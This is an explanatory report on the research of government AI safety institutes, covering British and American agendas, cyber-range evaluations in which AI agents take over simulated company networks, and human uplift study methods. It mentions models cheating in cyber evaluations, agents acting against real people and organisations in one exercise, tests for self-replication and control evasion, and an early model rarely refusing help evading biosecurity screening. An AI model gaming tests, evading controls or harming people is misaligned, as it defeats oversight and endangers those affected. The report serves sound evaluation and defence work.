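# The Technical Research of Government AI Safety Institutes: Evaluations, Foundational Safety Research and Horizon Scanning

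## What AI safety institutes are and how their research is organised

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that studies the risks of advanced AI, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, and has been renamed twice. Neither institute still has "safety" in its name, but "AI safety institute" remains the general term.

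*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, identifies three traits shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three institutes are technical institutions inside government, have a mandate that covers the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and have no regulatory powers. Other governments have copied the model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. Since November 2024, many of them have worked together in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

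### Why governments founded them

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament, is the fullest account of the motives for creating a safety institute. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". The paper defines the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

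Several arguments support that slogan. Companies were testing their own models without a common standard, and no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Ministers who do not understand a technology will regulate it badly. The government also expected safer AI to make people and firms in Britain more willing to adopt it.

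National security seems to be the strongest argument for having a government body, rather than a private one, test models. A private auditor could in principle set a common standard for tests, but it could not easily check a model's answers against secret knowledge about weapons. The argument about verification is sound, but it assumes that companies will give government testers access.

### Regulators, companies and private evaluators

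According to its founding paper, the British institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A worrying test result therefore does not by itself stop a release, because it goes to a company or a minister, who may or may not act on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on the companies' goodwill to test them.

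The European Union's AI Office has a safety unit that does much the same work as an institute, but the office is also a regulator. It can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy site.

Safety institutes differ from AI companies mainly in that they have no product to sell. The UK government wanted assessments free of the commercial pressure on a laboratory that tests its own model. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are also independent of the laboratories' sales and run some of the same tests, but they lack public accountability, clearance for secret material and, usually, government funding. AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

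Public funding does not guarantee the institutes' independence. One criticism that IAPS collected is that their closeness to industry, though useful, might affect their impartiality. Other critics thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or specialised so narrowly that they neglected fairness, bias and national competitiveness.

### Evaluations, foundational research and horizon scanning

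An evaluation is a test of an AI model under set conditions, usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes an evaluation in which staff and government partners wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They repeated and reworded the questions to build a large set, put them to a variety of models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Many substantial replies would suggest that the developer had not trained the model well enough to refuse. AISI notes that the test covers only text, takes one question at a time, and measures whether the model complies. It does not measure whether the advice would help someone commit the crime.

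That last limit reflects the difference between capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. The embezzlement test is closer to a propensity evaluation. A model may be able to write an attack program but refuse, or it may agree and write a useless one.

Other terms for tests need only a line each:

- A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with AI than with a baseline such as internet search.
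- A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can try out a multi-step attack without touching real systems.
- An agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps on its own. More and more tests are of agents rather than of single answers.
- Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, training or more computing, before judging what it can do. Without it a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.
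- Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals and filters. They are weakest in an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, because anyone can run such a model and alter it.

Foundational research aims to produce methods and knowledge, and need not concern any particular model. UK AISI's alignment team, for example, works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Part of its work is to look for mathematical proofs that if a training process has converged (settled into a stable end state), the resulting system will have some property, such as honesty. These proofs don't establish whether real training converges, so other researchers have to look for experimental evidence that it does. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post published the day after the agenda, the team explains that it starts with such basic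 research because it thinks no known technical measure is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new capabilities, risks and opportunities. In autumn 2025 UK AISI published findings from expert interviews about the remaining barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Such a study yields no score, but a government that knows the barriers can watch for when one is overcome. Horizon scanning also covers benefits. AISI's list of its posts includes a February 2026 pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks.

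These kinds of work overlap. When the institute repeats a test on every new model, the results show a trend, which is one of the better tools for looking ahead. The founding paper listed three functions: evaluations, foundational research and the exchange of information. It did not list horizon scanning separately, but stated the hope that evaluations would also serve as an early warning system.

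### The British agenda of May 2025

Britain's government announced the institute's new name in February 2025. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the change came with a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. The institute's 2023 founding paper already covered both safety and security, so this changed the emphasis rather than the scope. The founding paper also included plans to test for biased outputs and discrimination, but no heading in the later plan covers either, and people still disagree about this change.

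That later plan is the research agenda of 6 May 2025, the fullest description any institute has published of its own research, although AISI withholds some methods and aims as too sensitive. The institute chose six "risk domains" by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it notably worse, and whether a government-backed body is the right one to work on solutions.

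- Cyber misuse is the use of AI to attack computer systems. The team already had more than 80 automated tests. It also used "expert probing", in which specialists work with a model by hand, because quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. Cyber ranges were still a plan.
- Dual-use science concerns models that are very good at scientific work, which is valuable and open to misuse. The agenda gives no details of this domain.
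- Criminal misuse covers other kinds of crime. The embezzlement test belongs here. The team works with the Home Office and the police to identify where AI gives a criminal more than the internet or the dark web already does.
- Autonomous systems is the domain for AI that escapes human control or does serious harm without real oversight. Staff borrowed methods such as fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, split each feared ability into smaller ones, and built tests for the parts, often on mock websites and networks. One set of 50 tasks covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Propensity evaluations, for such things as self-preservation and the evasion of controls, were mostly still to come.
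- Societal resilience deals with what happens as AI spreads through an economy: over-reliance, markets that become unstable because many agents interact, lost jobs, dependence of power or water systems on AI. This was new in 2025. Its planned methods were usage data, interviews, case studies and field observation.
- Human influence covers manipulation, deception and emotional dependence. The main method is the experiment with human participants. In one study, built as a game, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender, while the other may be under instruction to lie. A chatbot can take either part.

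Research in the listed domains was at different stages. Cyber misuse had a working set of tests and a method for checking for gaps in them, while societal resilience had a plan for gathering data.

Two general programmes serve all six. Staff in one of them, Science of Evaluations, stress-test the claims and statistical methods that UK AISI and other organisations use, and try to predict how a new model will score before anyone tests it. Long tests of agents are expensive and so yield few data points. One remedy the staff were exploring is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an AI model's skill on one task partly from results on related tasks and related models. A handful of runs can then support a firmer conclusion than they would alone, but that conclusion depends on assumptions about which tasks and models resemble each other.

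The other programme, Capabilities Post-Training, does elicitation. Its researchers write better prompts, build specialised tools, try different agent designs and sometimes train a model further. In May 2025 AISI reported that its agent held the best result on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, and third place among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Those rankings are long out of date, but they show that government staff could then get about as much out of a model as anyone publishing results. Without that skill, low scores in the institute's tests would be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

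The "solutions" section of the agenda moves from measuring risks to reducing them. The conceptual work consists of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Older safety-critical industries also use them. Writing even a sketch of one reveals steps that nobody yet has evidence for, and these gaps help researchers decide which experiments to run next. The empirical work tests whether proposed protections withstand attack. UK AISI also studies the oversight of AI agents and safeguards against misuse. When a problem needs more people than it employs, it writes up the problem and offers grants to outside researchers.

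#### Three routes to influence

A body that cannot give orders has to affect the world through other people, and AISI names three ways in which it tries to.

One purpose is to inform ministers, security agencies and allied governments, sometimes directly. On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors added that they "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee and presented the letter as one of the grounds for a new set of international principles on human control of AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Calls with the heads of AI companies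 and other conversations also fed into the decision to introduce the principles, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

Another route is to turn findings into protocols, which are shared best practices and standards that developers and other governments might adopt. The last is to work with developers as a technical partner. Staff test models before release, report dangerous abilities and weak safeguards to them, and suggest remedies. A developer can fix a fault in days, while a standard takes years, but this route depends entirely on the developer's consent.

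### What has changed since the agenda

UK AISI does not seem to have replaced the agenda. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes only one under that title, from May 2025, and its website still linked to a research agenda page at the end of November. The institute's organisation has changed, though. Newer posts carry labels such as Red Team, Chem-Bio and Model Transparency, which are not among the 2025 headings. According to *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a 2026 job advertisement, the Red Team has three sub-teams, one of which looks for misalignment in frontier systems. At least some of the institute's work on biology, which the agenda did not describe, is now public. On 26 October 2026 the institute published two studies of biological AI models.

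UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) is the closest thing to a revised statement of priorities. In 2025, much of the testing focused on the period just before a model's release. The paper's main new point is that risks are now appearing earlier, while companies are still developing a model. UK AISI also holds that several of the practices for managing these risks have fallen behind. It wants to help developers agree on better practices, which could later feed into formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements.

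The government has since added to the institute's duties. In a statement of 30 November, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office offered companies independent evaluation of their models and gave other countries access to the institute's expertise. It also committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The statement mentions another £500 million from the Budget, but that money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

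### The American mandate

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from an advocacy group. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This described the institute poorly, since it had never had the power to limit anyone, but it made clear enough that the administration wanted the institute to help American industry.

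The second change had less to do with the institute. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump has since called it "a much more accurate term". AI developers usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but in American government documents it, or the short form "SI", now covers any AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who had said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September 2026. By 12 October UK AISI was referring to its American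 partner as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center's tasks stayed the same when its name changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks in nearly the same words as in June 2025. The only differences are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" twice replaces the name of a particular NIST laboratory. Three parts of the list are most relevant to research.

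CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", though NIST does not define "demonstrable". These examples omit loss of human control, which is a whole research domain at UK AISI and the subject of much of its work on solutions. The difference between the institutes is less sharp in practice, because CAISI has published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which concerns what models tend to do. CAISI's role in unclassified testing is also in tension with the British argument that governments should run tests because they hold secret knowledge. The TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs, partly addresses this by bringing in specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health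 and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, according to a March presentation (NIST, 2026).

The institute also assesses foreign models, work that has no counterpart in the British agenda. It compares the capabilities of American systems with those of "adversary" countries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and checks them for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence. By March 2026 NIST listed "rapid-fire" evaluation of Chinese frontier models as one of the institute's four types of testing, alongside general capabilities, national security and agent security. This work is partly ordinary measurement and partly competition between states. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 asked for tests of whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

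Another part of the work is writing guidelines and voluntary standards, which NIST has traditionally done. In early 2026 the agency released draft guidance on automated evaluations for public comment, and publications on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI after its release. The institute also has to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual job for a body that measures risk. Its first focus area in the March presentation is the spread of AI through the American economy. To that end, NIST planned to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, and was holding roundtables on what keeps hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting it.

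## Britain's cyber tests: from single tasks to simulated company networks

UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. According to its April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short hacking puzzles, and then built simulations of attacks on whole company networks. It made the tests harder because the models kept improving. In 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. By the end of 2026 two models had taken over a well-protected simulated network without human help.

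### How the institute builds a test

AISI bases its cyber tests on possible harms. Its staff meet specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises the country on cyber defence, to identify ways AI could make attacks much more damaging. The 2025 agenda gives two examples, attacks on critical national infrastructure and the growth of profitable cybercrime. For each scenario, AISI lists the skills a model would need and tries to establish how expert a person would have to be to get the model to use them. A high score in the resulting tests should therefore point to a harm identified in advance, but the method provides no tests for attacks that nobody anticipated.

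The tasks that test these skills are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden piece of data, the "flag". A program can score the result, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 95 such tasks in spring 2026. They have four levels of difficulty, from technically minded non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the harder tasks, which test skills such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code and taking apart disguised malware.

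Human working time provides a second scale of difficulty. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that the institute timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person about 12 hours. (The institute also uses these times to track progress, and found that the length of task a model can manage was doubling every few months.)

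Each model attempts each task several times because its results can vary. In the spring 2026 comparisons, models usually made five attempts per task, with a limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. On the harder tasks, a model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A model's score at each difficulty level is its average success rate on the tasks at that level.

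AISI also uses expert probing to find the most a model can do, which automated tasks can miss. Mixed teams of security and AI specialists look for the least human help an agent needs to complete a task, and test the model's limits in open-ended sessions before and after its release. This is closer to how a skilled attacker would use a model. But it relies on expert judgement, so other specialists might get more out of the same model, and nobody can repeat a session exactly on the next model. Probing seems better suited to finding the limit of one model's abilities than to showing a trend across models.

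Even an expert-level task tests only one skill. Someone who attacks a company has to get from one machine to the next, remember what they have learned, and keep going for hours, days or weeks. AISI built its cyber ranges to test these longer attacks. According to AISI, experts designed the early ranges by arranging machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of attack. The attacker starts with access to the network, so these ranges do not measure how hard it is to get in.

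### The first two ranges

In March 2026 the institute published a study, listed on its blog as *How do frontier AI agents perform in multi-step cyber-attack scenarios?*, that tested seven language models on two ranges (simulated networks). The ranges are meant to keep attacks away from real systems, but in a later exercise, which the institute disclosed that summer, agents acted against real people and organisations.

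The better known of the two ranges is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* reports that the network has roughly 20 machines in four sub-networks and that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The other range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, but an attacker also has to get through ordinary office systems.

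None of the seven models finished either range. The first complete attack on The Last Ones came later, in April, and the first on Cooling Tower in May. A pass rate would have been zero for all seven models and hidden any difference in ability, so counting completed steps is more informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the older models in AISI's April comparison, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Those 16 steps may represent much more or less than half of the attack's difficulty, because a model can complete ten easy steps in minutes and then spend the rest of its budget on the eleventh.

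### What the two scores tell a defender

AISI reports two figures for a range: the mean number of steps completed and the share of attempts that reach the end. If a model makes ten attempts on a 20-step range, and three finish while seven stop after completing step 12, the mean is 14.4 steps and the share that reach the end is 30%.

- Mean steps: (3 × 20 + 7 × 12) / 10 = 144 / 10 = 14.4
- Completion rate: 3 / 10 = 30%

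The completion rate is the chance that a single attempt takes over the whole network, so an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high rate. If attempts were independent and nothing prevented more of them, a rate of 30% would give a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and a 97% chance in ten. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the victim, who can then close the gap. A company that notices failed attacks is therefore much safer than the completion rate suggests, while one that misses them is less safe.

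The mean roughly indicates how far an intruder gets, including in failed attempts. This matters because an attacker who has completed 12 of 20 steps may already have reached something valuable. But no attempt in the example ended near step 14. Another model that stopped at step 14 in six attempts and at step 15 in the other four would have the same mean but a completion rate of zero, and most defenders would rather face that model.

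The step at which attempts stop can be more useful than either figure. If seven out of ten stop after step 12, whatever protects the next step is working, at least against this model, and a company without that protection knows what to install first.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In AISI's tests, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score.

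Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven. That is only slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the gain in the mean came from the three complete attempts. The sample is also small. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

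Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the test could not show whether the model would be good at attacking industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It scored 71.4% on the expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Yellow. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview earlier in April, and the gap between the two Mythos Preview scores is larger than GPT-5.5's lead, so these results are not a sound basis for ranking the models. On The Last Ones, AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and in May gave the figure as three.

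AISI's main conclusion from GPT-5.5 was that the recent gains in cyber capability extended beyond a single family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. AISI thought the gains came from general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer trying only to build a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at hacking, and a government cannot deal with the problem by talking to one company.

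In May AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI noted that a model can become notably more capable between versions, without any new release. An evaluation result applies only to the version tested, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model just once.

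By then the single tasks had become too easy for the models. Six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A test that a model always passes cannot show how much better the next model is. AISI expected its undefended ranges to become too easy as well, and announced in April that it would build hardened and defended ones.

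### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI again worked with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the two OpenAI models in its title and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems. Their protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The models had a network connection but no account. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

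The main difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy had no intended solution. It also followed many of the recommended defensive practices. In the earlier ranges, designers arranged weaknesses into a chain, so a solution was certain to exist and the model only had to find it. This is a fair criticism of those ranges, because a real company's weaknesses are not arranged to lead to its most valuable data.

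GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 out of 11, excluding a twelfth attempt that was stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the old model and the new ones. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

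The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest attempt, which cost about $50 in model usage. The median attempt is a better guide. It took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model cut both time and cost by more than 60%. Both amounts are much less than a company would pay a specialist for two days' work.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, combine what they learned from different systems, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is some evidence that the models were doing original security research and not just repeating known methods, which would have been less useful on a network with no prepared route.

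#### Conditions on the result

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, since skill can't be judged from a refusal. But the result is only weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released model, because an attacker would first have to get around its safeguards.

The biggest limitation seems to be that nobody was defending the network. Software on the machines could block some actions automatically, but no security team was on watch, and neither people nor AI responded to alarms. The median attempt lasted 15 hours with one model and almost two days with the other, a long time for an intruder to stay unnoticed in a company with staff on duty. It is unknown how many of the 23 successful attacks a competent team would have stopped.

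An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage AISI had meant to test. The 100% completion rate is therefore for an easier range than the one AISI designed. The error probably does not explain the whole result, because the successful models still had to defeat the inner defences, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time despite presumably having the same advantage. But the result is not evidence that the models can break into such a company from the open internet.

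The test also differed from real life in several smaller ways. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well on its simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Other differences may have made the attack harder, because the fictional company had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old equipment, both of which often help real intruders.

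AISI adds that its figures may be too low, because better tools around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

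Zero Energy fits the second condition fairly well, because the models had a single objective and worked out their own way to reach it. However, a network with no one watching may not count as a hardened target. The range is weak evidence about the first condition, because it simulated one company and the condition concerns many real systems.

### From a range to a real attack

After the April tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Zero Energy extends the conclusion to a network with stronger controls, but does not show whether a model can avoid being caught.

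Results from Irregular, a company that helped build AISI's tasks, suggest that this is a real gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every attempt at the company's individual challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. In challenges that required it to evade detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although it had done much better than Sol on Zero Energy, where detection had few consequences.

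Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the 11 successes on a range that AISI calls hardened. Probably "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations built different targets. A company that has read only about Zero Energy might decide that strong security is no longer worth paying for, but Irregular's results are a reason to keep paying for it.

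AISI accepts the objection about defenders. In April it promised ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has protection on the machines, but not yet the people or systems that would respond to an attack. Until the institute runs such a test, it seems fair to treat its completion rates as success rates for an attacker nobody is looking for. This is a fairly realistic picture of some organisations, especially small ones at night, but not of a bank. Separately, a success may not always reflect the skill a test is meant to measure, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

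#### Evidence from real attacks

If models have been this capable since April, one would expect attacks to have increased. In the spring, sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. One of their points, recorded in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. For months the figures seemed to support them. Software makers were releasing security updates at record rates, but as late as 22 September attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

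That changed in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers used freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

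These attacks resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy, because they exploit known weaknesses in organisations that have neglected basic security. The earlier range therefore looks like a reasonable guide to the kind of harm that followed about half a year later, although the NCSC attributes much of that harm to the spread of ready-made frameworks, which no range measures. The NCSC's account so far shows no sign of attackers using AI to do original research against well-protected networks, as the two models did on Zero Energy.

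Attackers' use of open models also limits how much protection safeguards on commercial models can provide. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on its cyber tests. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the July gap held, a model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027.

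The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day of publication, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Both measures help against attacks that the NCSC already sees, so the advice is useful even to someone who doubts that Zero Energy resembles a real company.

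#### Use of the same skills in defence

A model that can find a weakness can report it to the owner. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineering and security staff had frontier models search its live cloud environment for settings that left it open to attack. The government's cyber coordination centre, which the NCSC runs jointly with the science department, carried out a similar exercise with AISI's help and published it in June 2026 as *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Both exercises used real systems, which avoids one of the main objections to ranges. But finding a fault with the owner's permission is easier than exploiting it while the owner is defending against it, so such exercises provide evidence more about defence than about attack.

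People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from these models. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attacks were likely to increase because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. AISI's published ranges cannot test this argument because they use AI models only as attackers.

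## Human uplift studies and the testing of biological and chemical risks

UK AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. In biology and chemistry, what a person can do with a model's help usually matters more, because someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Human uplift studies try to measure this by comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

### What a score on biology questions leaves out

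Much of the testing in this field examines the model by itself. A recent example from a private evaluator is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It ran biology benchmarks (fixed collections of questions or tasks) on versions of the model with and without safeguards, and found no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models.

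The tests also showed that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. This is a good argument for benchmarks, which are quick enough to reveal a problem while the developer can still fix it.

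Benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how much a model would help a novice. A novice has to think of the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the advice by hand. If a model answers nine out of ten expert questions correctly, a novice who can't tell which answer is wrong may still fail. The novice might also have found the correct answers with a search engine, in which case the model added little. Benchmarks can understate a model's help too, since a model with a modest score might be very good at explaining to a beginner why an experiment failed.

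### How a randomised study works

A human uplift study is usually a randomised controlled trial, the method that medicine uses to test drugs. Researchers recruit people who resemble those they are worried about, such as people with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use an AI model. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be more able or more motivated, and researchers could not separate the effect of the AI from the effects of ability and motivation.

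All participants get the same task and the same amount of time. In a misuse study, the task has to be a harmless stand-in that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. Graders score the results without knowing who had access to AI, so their expectations can't affect the marks. Participants do know, because they can see whether they are talking to a chatbot.

Uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, so it can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that organisations use the word in conflicting ways. RAND, an American research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, while UK AISI tied it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which involve no human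 participants. Two "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things and not be comparable.

### How many participants a study needs

Suppose that in a study, 21 of the 60 participants with AI complete the task, compared with 12 of the 60 without it.

- Success rate with AI: 21 / 60 = 35%
- Success rate without AI: 12 / 60 = 20%
- Uplift: 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points

An uplift of 15 points means that AI made success 1.75 times as likely, but another 120 people would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 60), or about 8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 31 points.

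At the bottom of that range, AI makes no difference or slightly hinders people, while at the top it raises the success rate from 20% to about 51%. A government would presumably want to respond differently to these two cases, but it can't tell from the study which one it faces.

A result of no uplift would be hardly more informative. If 12 people had succeeded in each group, the interval would run from about −14 to 14 points, so the study could not rule out an uplift almost as large as the one in the first example. People making safety decisions can easily misread "no significant difference" as "no danger".

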